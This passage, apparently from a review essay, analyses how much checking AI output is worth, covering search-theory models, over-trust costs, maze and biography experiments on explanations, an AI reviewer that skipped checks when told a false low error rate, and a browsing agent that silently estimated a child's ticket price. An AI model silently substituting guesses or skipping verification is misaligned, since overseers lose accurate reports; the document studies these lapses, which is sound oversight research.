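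Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, study the related question of how common a problem is across many items, for instance whether 10% or 20% of an AI's responses break a safety policy. They worked out how to combine cheap and expensive checks to answer it at the lowest cost. For each item, their method, SCALE, asks an AI judge, asks a human, or asks the AI and then decides whether to ask a human too. After every answer it updates a measure of how strongly the evidence favours one rate over the other, and it stops when that measure crosses a preset limit.

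SCALE requests human verdicts on the items where they would add the most information to the AI's report. In its simulations, the AI judge is right about 80% of the items with a real problem and 80% of those without one. An item the judge flags has a 31% chance of being a real problem if 10% of all items are problems, and a 50% chance if 20% are. A human verdict on a flagged item therefore helps to tell the two overall rates apart. For an unflagged item, the chances are only 3% and 6%, so a human verdict helps much less.

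Ham and colleagues proved that, as the tolerated chance of a wrong conclusion shrinks towards zero, SCALE's cost approaches the lowest any valid method could achieve. In a simulation with a 1% chance of error in each direction and human verdicts costing ten times as much as AI ones, SCALE cost 1,093 units, compared with 1,718 for humans alone and 2,021 for the AI alone. That was 36% less than humans alone, and the saving rose to 39% for a much stricter test. SCALE saved nothing over humans alone when a human verdict cost twice as much as an AI one, and nothing over the AI alone when it cost fifty times as much.

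These results assume that human verdicts are always right, that the items are independent, and that the user buys a fixed pool of items in advance. The main version also requires the AI judge's error rates to be known. Another version estimates them from a pilot sample judged by both the AI judge and a human, which adds to the cost. If the AI judge is worse on the items at hand than in the pilot, for instance because it shares blind spots with the AI that produced them, the guarantees no longer hold. SCALE determines only how common errors are overall, so an analyst could use it to find out whether the AI's error rate is above q* but would still have to decide which briefs to check.

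## How long to keep checking

So far each check has taken a fixed time, but the analyst also decides when to stop. Search theory, which grew out of work for the US Navy during the Second World War, deals with this kind of decision. The mathematician Bernard Koopman studied how to spend limited time looking for a target such as a submarine. If a searcher looks steadily, with no clue to where the target is, the chance of not having found it falls by the same proportion every minute.

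Lijo treats checking as a search of this kind. If an error is there, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the mean search time. Huang and colleagues mention the same curve as a common choice for the link between effort and catch rate. If κ is five minutes, the analyst finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. Every five minutes of looking finds 63% of the errors that are still left, so each stretch finds fewer than the one before.

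### The best time to stop

Assume that a brief contains at most one error that matters, that repairs always work, that the analyst never rejects a correct figure, and that the analyst decides in advance how long to look. A brief then costs, on average,

V + q s(V) R + q (1 − s(V)) c

minutes, for checking, repairs and escaped errors. After V minutes, the chance that the brief contains an error the analyst has not found is q e^(−V/κ). One more minute finds that error with a probability of about 1/κ, and finding it saves c − R minutes. The extra minute is therefore worth spending as long as

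q e^(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ > 1.

The analyst should stop when the left-hand side has fallen to 1. Solving for V gives

V = κ ln(q/q*), where q* = κ/(c − R).

For the brief, with κ at five minutes, q* is 5/590, or 0.85%. If the AI's error rate is lower than that, even the first minute of checking isn't worth the time. The break-even rate for the perfect ten-minute check was twice as high, 1.7%, because the analyst had to spend all ten minutes or none. Here the analyst can stop after a quick look, and the first minutes of checking are the most likely to turn up an error.

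| Error rate | Best checking time (minutes) | Share of errors caught | Escaped errors per 1,000 briefs | Total cost per brief (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 5 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 8.5 | 14.4 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 8.5 | 18.3 |
| 30% | 17.8 | 97% | 8.5 | 25.8 |

### Why a better AI may not mean fewer escaped errors

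Above q*, the number of escaped errors does not depend on the AI's error rate. A calibrated analyst lets through 8.5 errors per thousand briefs whether the AI gets 30% of them wrong or 1%, because the analyst stops checking once the chance of an unfound error is so low that another minute is not worth spending. That point depends on how long errors take to find and what they cost, not on the AI's error rate. With a worse AI, the analyst only takes longer to reach it.

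If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the analyst saves eleven and a half minutes of checking per brief, but the colleague who uses the briefs finds as many mistakes as before. The number of mistakes that reach the colleague starts to fall only when the error rate drops below 0.85%, at which point the analyst stops checking altogether.

The formula also implies that every tenfold fall in the error rate cuts checking time by the same amount, κ ln 10, as long as the analyst still has a reason to check. If an escaped error did as much harm as losing 6,000 minutes, improving the AI from 90% to 99% accuracy would save 11.5 minutes of checking per brief, and so would improving it from 99% to 99.9%, although the second gain is much smaller in percentage points.

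Making errors easier to find does reduce the number that go uncaught. If each figure in the brief comes with a link to its source, and this cuts the mean search time to one minute, the break-even rate and the share of briefs that go out with an error both fall to 0.17%. At a 10% error rate, the best checking time drops from 12.3 minutes to 4.1. At a 1% error rate, it rises from 0.8 minutes to 1.8, because checking was barely worthwhile before and is now a good use of time. The total cost falls in both cases.

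Lijo points out that the mathematics dates back to Koopman, who showed in the 1950s that a searcher with several places to look should ignore those where the target is unlikely to be and search the others until it is equally likely to remain undetected in each. By the same reasoning, an analyst should spend 12.3 minutes on a brief with a 10% risk of error and 4.3 minutes on one with a 2% risk, after which each has a 0.85% chance of containing an error the analyst missed. This assumes the analyst has time for both, which is often untrue when many answers are waiting.

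### What over-trust costs

An analyst who over-trusts the AI by a factor m believes that its error rate is q/m. Putting q/m into the formula for the best checking time gives a check that is κ ln m minutes too short. The error rate in the finished briefs is then m times q*, so the extra errors amount to (m − 1)q* per brief, and each costs c − R minutes more than if the analyst had found it. Since q*(c − R) equals κ, the extra errors cost (m − 1)κ minutes. Subtracting the time saved on checking leaves a net loss of

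κ(m − 1 − ln m).

Suppose the AI gets 10% of briefs wrong and the analyst believes it is 1%. The analyst checks each brief for under a minute instead of 12.3 minutes, and the share of briefs that go out with an error rises from 0.85% to 8.5%. The analyst spends about 12 minutes less on each brief, including time saved on repairs, so a firm that times only its analysts would see an improvement. But the extra errors take up other people's time, and the total time per brief rises by 33.5 minutes.

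Under-trust by the same factor costs less. The formula still holds, with m below 1.

| Factor by which the belief is off | Loss from over-trust (minutes per brief) | Loss from under-trust (minutes per brief) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 33.5 | 7.0 |

Checking time changes only with the logarithm of the believed error rate, while escaped errors rise in proportion to m. Someone who overestimates the error rate tenfold checks for eleven and a half extra minutes, some of them wasted, while underestimating it tenfold saves the same amount of time but lets through ten times as many errors. The table also shows that a belief within a factor of two of the true rate does very little harm.

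Lijo's conclusion that it is better to err on the side of suspicion holds only when the AI is wrong often enough. The over-trust column assumes an error rate above m times q*, which is 8.5% for a factor of ten. At lower error rates, the over-trusting analyst does not check at all, so the loss is at most the small value of the skipped check. At a true error rate of 1%, an analyst who believes it is 0.1% loses about four seconds per brief, while one who believes it is 10% loses seven minutes. For a factor of ten, too much suspicion loses more time than too much trust when the error rate is below about 3%. Finding out whether an AI's error rate is below 3% itself takes a good deal of checking.

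Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, find a similar asymmetry with a different model. Their workers divide limited effort among projects, so putting more effort into one raises its chance of success but leaves room for fewer projects. When workers judge the AI's ability correctly, a larger and more capable AI always raises total output. When they underrate it, output still rises, but more slowly. When they overrate it, they cut their effort so much that, over some range, a more capable AI lowers total output.

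The search model can produce the same reversal if trust grows faster than the AI improves. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but a previously calibrated analyst overreacts and believes it is 1%. The total cost per brief then rises from 18.3 to 26.3 minutes.

### Other ways of finding errors

The constant rate of escaped errors depends on the exponential curve, which fits a checker who searches without a plan and for whom all errors are equally hard to find. But many errors are harder to find than others. If the analyst tends to spot glaring errors early and the rest are subtle, each further minute finds a smaller share of the remaining errors. Lijo tested this case with the curve 1 − e^(−√(V/κ)) and found that the escape rate is not constant. With the analyst's numbers, it falls from 2.4% to 0.7% when the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, so in this case a more accurate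 AI does lead to fewer errors in the finished work.

If the analyst stops at the first error instead of always checking for the planned time, the result changes slightly in the other direction. Each brief that reaches the end of the search still has a 0.85% chance of containing an error, but fewer of a worse AI's briefs get that far, because the analyst has found and fixed the error in more of them. Overall, 0.84% of briefs go out with an error when the AI gets 2% wrong, and 0.60% when it gets 30% wrong.

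Whatever the shape of the detection curve, over-trust never makes a longer check worthwhile or reduces the number of escaped errors, because the value of looking longer is proportional to how likely the checker thinks an error is. The exact loss, κ(m − 1 − ln m), does depend on the curve being exponential.

In one field experiment, people using AI worked faster and made more mistakes, as the model describes. Lijo restates the results of Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who deliberately gave consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes, and 70.6% were right. Those who also had an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% were right. Using the AI saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes to fix. The consultants may have over-trusted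 GPT-4, but Lijo notes that well-informed people who thought little was at stake would also have checked little, and that the published data can't separate the two explanations.

### A test on an AI reviewer

Lijo's own experiment separates them by controlling what the checker believes. The reviewer in all 540 sessions was Claude Sonnet 5.5, the model that checked more often as the error rate in its prompt rose. Lijo, an independent researcher, tested no other model as a reviewer, and no people took part.

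Each draft gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, taken from quarterly filings made after the models' training data were collected. Lijo planted one error in some drafts, such as a figure from the wrong period or one with two digits swapped, and the rest had no errors. The reviewer could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole draft, so the number of lookups measured the reviewer's effort.

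In one part of the experiment, Lijo fixed the number of lookups and gave the reviewer only faulty drafts. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. An exponential curve with a mean search time of 3.1 lookups fitted these results slightly better than a straight line, but the fit is rough. The curve implies 62% with three lookups, compared with the 48% observed.

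When the reviewer could choose how many lookups to make, it made either none or all nine in 96% of the reviews where the prompt gave the true error rate, rather than following the curve. A short check was worth something, because the reviewer's first lookup landed on the faulty line about twice as often as a random one would have. If every lookup had been equally likely to find the error, the first would have been worth no more than the last, and checking everything or nothing would have been sensible. Lijo estimates that the reviewer lost only a few minutes per draft by checking this way. The experiment could not show whether the escape rate stays constant, because nine lookups found every planted error and nothing escaped at error rates of 10% or more.

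Lijo tested over-trust by giving the reviewer 40 drafts, 30% of them wrong, once with a prompt that gave the true error rate and once with a prompt that gave the rate as 3%.

| Error rate stated in the prompt | Reviews with no lookups | Briefs that went out with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (true) | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| 3% | 29 of 40 | 22.5% |
| 3%, with an instruction to treat the figure as unverified | 26 or more of 40 | 17.5% |

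The prompt put a lookup at three minutes and an escaped error at ten hours. At those times, over-trust saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes lost later to escaped errors. When its prompt put the rate at 3%, the reviewer averaged about two lookups per draft. That is close to the best number under the fitted curve, but hardly any individual reviews made exactly two.

The loss came entirely from looking less. The reviewer corrected the draft whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, so all 16 escaped errors came from reviews that never looked at such a line. A warning helped little. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the extra instruction, the reviewer noted that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing.

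The result shows that a false track record can make an AI reviewer stop checking, which matters to anyone who uses one model to check another. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, though. Lijo planned to compare the two, but the model that wrote the natural drafts made no errors in 140 briefs.

### Pricing attention by the uncertainty it removes

In the search model, the cost of checking is proportional to the time spent. Economists also use rational inattention, an approach that goes back to the economist Christopher Sims, in which attention costs more the more uncertainty it removes. It uses Shannon's measure of information, which Howard criticised for ignoring consequences. Here, though, Shannon's measure sets only the cost of thinking, and the consequences enter separately as the stakes of the decision.

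For a yes-or-no question where the chance of "yes" is p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Uncertainty is 0.69 when p is 50%, 0.33 when p is 10% or 90%, and zero when the answer is certain. Thinking takes λ minutes for each unit of uncertainty it removes. Going from 50% sure to 90% sure removes 0.37 units, so it takes 0.37λ minutes.

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, use this cost to model a person who makes such a decision with or without help from a machine. If being right is worth S minutes more than being wrong, the person should think until the chance of being right is

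e^(S/λ) / (1 + e^(S/λ)),

and should decide at once if they are already surer than that. With S at 100 minutes and λ at 45.5, the target is 90%. A person who starts out 50% sure should spend 16.8 minutes thinking, one who starts out 85% sure should spend 4.4, and one who is already 95% sure should spend none.

Both people who think end up right 90% of the time, however much they knew at the start. The rate of escaped errors in the search model is constant for the same reason, which is that only the stakes and the cost of thinking determine the stopping point. In this model, the result holds only when being right is worth the same whichever answer is correct.

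The two models differ in how much the stakes matter. In the search model, doubling the loss from an error halves the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile. In the rational inattention example, doubling S to 200 minutes cuts the tolerated chance of a mistake from 10% to 1.2%, about an eightfold drop. An experiment that varied the stakes widely enough could show which model better matches how people behave.

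### When help from a machine increases effort

In the main model of Boyacı and colleagues, the machine examines part of the evidence without error. A negative report means the answer is "no", while a positive report makes "yes" more likely but not certain. The person then decides how much more thought to give the question.

Suppose an analyst screens a long list of companies, one in twenty of which is worth buying, with the same stakes and price of attention as before. On their own, the analyst should reject every company without examining any, because that is right 95% of the time. Now suppose an AI correctly rules out 90% of the list. Half of the remaining companies are worth buying, so the analyst spends 16.8 minutes on each. The average effort rises from zero to 1.7 minutes per company, and accuracy rises from 95% to 99%.

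If half of the companies were worth buying to begin with, the analyst working alone would spend an average of 16.8 minutes on each, with 90% accuracy. An AI that ruled out enough bad companies that 80% of the rest were good would cut the average to 5.0 minutes and raise accuracy to 94%.

The AI thus increases effort when it makes a person consider a case they would otherwise have dismissed. Boyacı and colleagues prove that this happens when a "yes" is unlikely before the AI reports, attention is demanding (a higher λ), and a positive report still leaves real doubt. A person who finds thinking easy would have considered the case anyway. Suppose 15% of the companies are worth buying, and a positive report raises a company's chance of being worth buying to 50%. At λ = 45.5, the AI raises the analyst's average effort from 4.4 to 5.0 minutes. At λ = 34, it lowers it from 7.6 to 5.0. If tiredness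 or time pressure makes attention more demanding, as seems likely, the AI may add to the workload of the people who most need relief.

The AI also changes which mistakes people make. In the first example, the analyst working alone never buys a bad company and misses every good one. With the AI, the analyst wrongly buys 0.5% of the companies on the list and misses 0.5%. Boyacı and colleagues extended the model to machines that make mistakes or that the person does not fully trust. In the extended model, accuracy still never falls on average, and effort can also rise when a negative report casts doubt on a case that had looked certain to be good.

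In the search model, an AI's confidence ratings can also add to the analyst's work. When the average error rate is too low to justify checking any briefs, the ratings can identify a few that are risky enough to check.

### When good advice leads to worse decisions

Accuracy never falls in the model of Boyacı and colleagues because the question has only two possible answers. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, proved the same for any two-answer question, whatever the stakes or number of available actions, and for a wide class of attention costs. With three possible answers, accuracy can fall even if the advice is accurate and the person responds to it sensibly.

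In one example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 1 unit for the 30% of patients with a mild condition and 3 units for the 10% with a severe one. The other 60% have a condition for which treatment is harmful, with a value of −3. The doctor can examine each patient at a cost of one unit for each unit of uncertainty removed.

Without AI, the doctor's best policy is an examination that leads to treatment for 86% of the severe cases, 44% of the mild ones and 1% of those whom treatment would harm, with an average benefit to patients of 0.36 units. Now suppose an AI identifies every severe case, and the doctor treats them all. Treatment would harm two thirds of the remaining patients, and the possible gain for the mild cases is too small to justify examining anyone, so the doctor sends them all home. The average benefit falls to 0.30 units because the mild cases no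 longer get treatment.

After subtracting the effort of examining, the value of the doctor's decisions rises from 0.12 to 0.30 units per patient, so the AI is an improvement if the doctor's effort and the patients' health count equally. Chen and colleagues consider only the benefit because, in many workplaces, the person who checks bears the effort alone while others judge only the outcome. In such workplaces, an AI's advice can lower the quality of the work by making further checking seem no longer worthwhile, even if nobody over-trusts it.

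## Experiments that vary the cost of checking and the reward for accuracy

The models so far predict that people will check an AI's answer more when checking takes less effort or when they lose more from an error. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested both predictions in five experiments where people solved mazes with an AI's help. A larger maze takes more effort to solve but still has only one right answer, and a drawing of the route makes that answer easy to check.

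### The maze experiments

Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI suggested one. The mazes measured 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. The researchers first tried them on six people working alone. They kept an easy maze only if all six solved it, and a medium or hard one only if at least one failed.

The researchers simulated the AI and set its answers in advance so that 80% were right, close to the 83.5% that people in pilot studies got right alone. In some conditions the AI also showed its route. The route was correct when the exit was right but went through a wall when the exit was wrong, so anyone who traced it carefully would find the error.

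The participants were American crowdworkers on Prolific, who earned $4 for 20 minutes. They practised alone and then with the AI, learning after each maze whether they had been right. In the main phase they got no feedback, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was. In the first two experiments, people who got the easy and medium mazes solved 30, and the AI's suggestion was wrong on six. Those who got the hard mazes solved 15.

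Vasconcelos and colleagues report 731 participants, but the samples of their five experiments (340, 340, 286, 114 and 76) add up to 1,156 because the researchers reused some participants' data. The experiment on harder explanations compared 170 new people with 170 from the experiment on difficulty, and the one on easier explanations compared 31 new people with 255 from those two. Counting each person once gives 340 + 170 + 31 + 114 + 76 = 731. The reuse slightly weakens the experiments on harder and easier explanations, because they compare groups that the researchers recruited separately instead of randomly assigning people from one pool to conditions.

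### Difficulty, explanations and pay

The researchers plotted how often people accepted wrong answers, but nearly all the numbers they printed are estimates from a statistical model, with no unit given. The unit is most likely log-odds, and it can't be percentage points because one interval extends to 154. On the log-odds scale, a fall of 0.93 divides the odds of accepting a wrong answer by about 2.5, so a worker who would have accepted half of the wrong answers accepts 28% of them.

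| Change | Maze size | Estimated change in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze instead of easy, no route shown | – | +3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| Highlighted route instead of none | Easy | −0.16 | −2.17 to 1.68 |
| Highlighted route instead of none | Medium | −0.92 | −2.08 to 0.31 |
| Highlighted route instead of none | Hard | −1.74 | −2.76 to −0.89 |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions | Medium | −1.63 | −2.78 to −0.56 |
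| Highlighted route instead of written directions | Hard | −1.63 | −2.57 to −0.69 |
| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | Hard | −0.93 | −1.46 to −0.41 |
| Highlighted route instead of none, with bonuses | Hard | −2.47 | −3.36 to −1.72 |

Without a highlighted route, people accepted far more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the route clearly reduced overreliance only on hard mazes, which take the most work to solve alone. In an exploratory analysis, it also raised accuracy on those mazes. The researchers had predicted that it would make no difference on easy mazes, and they count this as confirmed. But the interval for easy mazes is wide, ranging from a ninefold decrease in the odds of accepting a wrong answer to a fivefold increase.

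Written directions ("left, up, right" and so on) contain the same information as a highlighted route, but the reader has to match each word to a step in the maze. People given written directions accepted more wrong answers than people shown the route. Further analysis found no difference between written directions and no explanation at any maze size.

Two more displays made errors easier to spot on the hard mazes. One stopped drawing the route where it hit a wall, and the other drew the route beyond that point in blue. Stopping the route reduced overreliance by 3.34 compared with showing no route (interval 1.31 to 5.36), though it was not clearly better than the ordinary highlight. None of the 15 people who saw the blue line accepted a wrong answer, but that is a small sample. Even if 18% of such workers would accept at least one wrong answer, about one in twenty groups of 15 would include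 none of them.

In the bonus experiment, each person earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. The larger bonus reduced overreliance, but showing the route reduced it more. Because everyone worked at both rates, some of the bonus's effect may come from the contrast, since one cent may feel insulting after 50.

### What people will give up for an easier check

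The last experiment used a method psychologists call cognitive effort discounting to measure how much its 76 participants valued a route. They chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with the suggestion and a route for fewer credits, starting at 50. If they chose to solve it without the route, the offer for solving it with the route went up. If they chose the route, that offer went down. After five choices, the difference between 100 and the final offer measured what the route was worth to them.

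People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in an easy one (interval 5 to 29). They also gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for written directions (interval 10 to 28). In a medium maze, 19 credits were worth just under two cents.

Part of this value may be unrelated to effort, because workers earned the credits only for correct answers. Someone who accepts the AI's suggestion unchecked is right 80% of the time and earns 80 credits on average, while someone who can catch every error at a glance and then find the right exit earns all 100. The route is worth up to 20 credits to that second person even if they don't mind effort.

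The printed formula for adjusting the offers also doesn't match the text's description. Under the formula, a worker who always took the easier option would see the offer go from 50 to 25, then up to 37.5, and end at about 33 instead of close to zero. If the software followed that formula, it understated how much the keenest users valued the easier option.

### Weighing costs or noticing errors

The rival account attributes overreliance to anchoring and to the trust that an explanation inspires. The written directions count against the claim about trust, because they did not increase overreliance. The effect of the bonus is harder still for this account to explain, because nothing on the screen changed except the pay, and an anchor that works automatically should hold as firmly at 50 cents as at one cent. A defender can reply that money makes people slow down and think, which psychologists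 who write about fast and slow thinking accept. But then people are responding to incentives, and the two accounts no longer differ much.

The results for highlighted routes are less decisive than they look. People may have decided to check because highlighting made checking quicker, or they may have glanced at the screen exactly as before and noticed more errors, because a line through a wall is easy to see. In the search model, both effects come from a shorter mean search time, but only the first involves a decision to check. Checking times would help to separate the two explanations, but the researchers don't report them.

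The pay suggests that money was not the workers' only motive. At $4 for 20 minutes, a worker's time is worth 20 cents a minute. If 20% of the AI's answers are wrong, a perfect check earns an extra ten cents on average when the bonus is 50 cents, which pays for 30 seconds of work. When the bonus is one cent, it pays for about half a second. Most of the experiments paid no bonus, yet the workers who saw the blue line rejected every wrong answer. They may have enjoyed the puzzle, wanted to do honest work or worried about their approval rating. The cost-benefit account can include all of these motives, but unless somebody measures them, it can be made to fit almost any result after the fact.

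Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues registered two experiments with questions about Wikipedia passages of either one or five paragraphs. They found no large effect and stopped early without reporting the numbers. They attribute this to the longer passages not really being harder. Many participants who had five paragraphs and no highlighting said they skimmed for key words, 7 of 17 in one study and at least 17 of 57 in the other. This explanation is plausible, but it shows why the cost-benefit account needs a measure of effort taken before the results come in.

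### What the mazes leave open

Checking the simulated AI was unusually straightforward, because a route through a wall always meant a wrong exit and a legal route always meant a right one. A real AI can give a convincing but wrong explanation, or reach the right answer by a bad argument. The two clearest displays also depend on software that detects where the route hits a wall. That software could simply withhold the answer, so these displays test whether people accept an answer that they can see is wrong. They provide little evidence about how to reveal errors that no program can find.

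Overreliance is also an awkward measure on the hardest mazes. A worker who solves fewer than 80% of them alone, and has no route to check, would get more right by accepting every AI answer. The experiment would still count each wrong answer they accepted as overreliance.

Crowdworkers solving mazes also face different conditions from professionals making decisions. Participants had a few cents at stake in a short session, and some enjoyed the task. In pilot studies, small changes such as adding a progress bar or naming the AI changed the results. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which clinicians had no time to read explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation. Those clinicians wanted a reliable error rate so that they would not have to check each answer.

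### Highlighted words help on easy decisions

A later experiment seems to contradict the maze results. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, asked 200 people to read short biographies and pick each person's profession from teacher, professor, physician, surgeon and psychologist. A simple AI model suggested an answer. For 97 of them, the screen also highlighted the words that counted most for and against the model's choice.

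Each participant first classified some biographies without the AI. Zhang and colleagues used these answers to score each biography's difficulty from 0, if everyone chose the same profession, to 1, if choices were spread evenly over all five. Participants then saw 19 biographies, each with a suggestion from the AI, and five of the suggestions were wrong. The wrong suggestions came from a set of 14 biographies on which most people in a pre-study had disagreed with the model, so accepting one was unlikely to reflect what the participant already thought.

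People accepted more wrong suggestions on harder biographies, as they had on harder mazes, but the highlighted words helped only on the easy biographies. In the fitted model, the odds of accepting the wrong answer for the easiest biography were about 2.4 times as high without highlighting as with it. The odds were equal at a difficulty score of about 0.5, where 60% of people agree on an answer, and for the hardest biography they were about 1.4 times as high with highlighting as without it. The researchers had expected the highlighting to make no difference on easy decisions, since people could make those themselves.

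The evidence for this pattern is moderate and rests on 14 biographies. The change in the effect with difficulty was statistically significant for accepting wrong answers (p = 0.039), but not for choosing the right profession (p = 0.118). The AI's wrong suggestions made people's answers worse than their unaided ones at every level of difficulty, with or without highlighting.

Difficulty means different things in the two experiments, which explains part of the contradiction. A hard maze takes a long time to solve but has one clear answer that anyone who persists will find, while a hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one but leaves the reader torn between two professions.

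The explanations also differ in how much they help with checking. A person can check a highlighted route by following the line and looking for a wall, without knowing which exit is right. Highlighted words show what influenced the model. If the model chose "physician" and the highlighted word is "patients", the reader learns why it chose that but not whether the person is a surgeon. Only a reader who already has a good idea of the answer can use the highlighting to see that the model went wrong. For a hard biography, the highlighting gives the reader another reason to believe the model without making its answer any easier to check.

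This probably explains the difference, as Zhang and colleagues also conclude, but neither experiment tested it directly. A direct test would give people both kinds of explanation for the same task.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to verify

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached that answer matters much less for a single decision.

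They compare checking an AI's answer to a well-known class of computing problems that seem slow to solve but are quick to check. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a valid colouring can take a very long time, but checking one takes a single look at each connection. Checking a route through a maze is also quick, because the checker looks only at the squares on the route.

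The same style of explanation can help people check an answer in one task and not in another. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia is enough to confirm the answer. But if someone asks whether a film review is favourable, a few highlighted words of praise are weak evidence, because the reviewer may go on to say that the film was terrible. Confirming the answer then means reading the whole review, which is as much work as answering the question without the AI.

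Even a checkable explanation may be able to support an answer but not rule it out. A legal route proves that an exit can be right, but an illegal route doesn't prove that no legal one exists. When the task is to find the nearest of three exits, Fok and Weld predict that one route would not help much, since another exit might be closer, but that the shortest routes to all three would. Similarly, the analyst can't use the brief's page references to find a loan that the AI left out.

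As evidence, they sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer and whether people with the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone.

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Results | People and AI together beat both alone |
|---|---|---|
| No | 24 | 3 |
| Yes | 5 | 5 |

In the three exceptions, people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing. The split is striking, but there were only five successes, and the researchers who judged which explanations allow verification already knew the results. One of the five used questions about Wikipedia, the kind of task on which the maze researchers had earlier found no large reduction in overreliance.

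Checkable explanations can make even a poor AI useful. Fok and Weld show this with an example of two people sorting images into 1,000 categories. Alone, one person is right 80% of the time and the other 50%, while the AI is right only 10% of the time. If the two people can tell perfectly when the AI is right, and solve the rest themselves, their accuracy rises to 82% and 55%. The gains are small because an explanation makes errors easier to find but not easier to fix. In the break-even rule, it lowers k but does not change R.

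Few explanations of this kind exist for the tasks people most want help with, such as diagnosis or predicting who will reoffend. Helena Vasconcelos, who led the maze study, said in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers have few techniques that make checking much easier than doing the task, and suggested, "Maybe we need to build some."

### Explanations that leave something out

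Some researchers have done the opposite and made the AI's help less convenient. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three designs that force people to think before relying on the AI with two ordinary kinds of AI explanation and with no AI at all. In 199 participants, the forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with the ordinary explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that people also accepted fewer of the AI's correct answers. They see forcing as a way of making it harder to accept the AI's answers.

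de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tried a milder version. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. All of them got a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, though the results varied with the difficulty of the task and with people's need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys hard thinking.

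The cost of checking alone gives no reason to leave out part of an explanation, because a complete one should be at least as easy to check. The partial explanations seem to have worked by giving people something to finish, which fits the forcing account better. The shortest-path task may also have helped, because people can't tell from a complete route and its length that every other route is longer. Even a full explanation would therefore leave them most of the checking to do.

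The effect of personality is also unsettled. De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that forcing was most helpful to people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking. In the hard mazes, need for cognition made no clear difference to how much the highlighted route helped, but an exploratory analysis of the medium mazes suggested that the route made less difference to people who enjoy thinking. If the forcing and medium-maze findings both hold, easier checking mainly helps the people who benefit less from forcing.

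### Checking the work of an AI agent

An AI agent that browses the web for several minutes produces an answer and a long record, or trace, of what it did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied how well people find errors in such traces in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). Grunde-McLaughlin also worked on the maze study. They ran three studies with an agent called Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

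In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks and could correct it as it worked. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated the price of a child's ticket because it couldn't find one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked only at the final result.

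Participants also disagreed about what counted as an error. One asked for six tuna recipes, noticed that the agent had found only five, and thought that was good enough. Since q includes only errors that matter to the user, two people who use the same agent for the same task may face different error rates.

The second study tried three summaries of the trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text citing the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

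| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers judged correctly | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 390 |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 525 |

People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart, which made the process most visible, did worst. The checklist took over two minutes longer than the flowchart, but for the analyst's brief, raising the catch rate from 39% to 65% would save about 15 minutes per brief at a 10% error rate. The comparison is only suggestive because each summary came with different tasks.

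For the last study, the team built an interface around the checklist and linked each item to the matching part of the trace. Each participant judged four answers with the new interface and four with the original display, and half of the answers were wrong. The reported averages imply the following counts.

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
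| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

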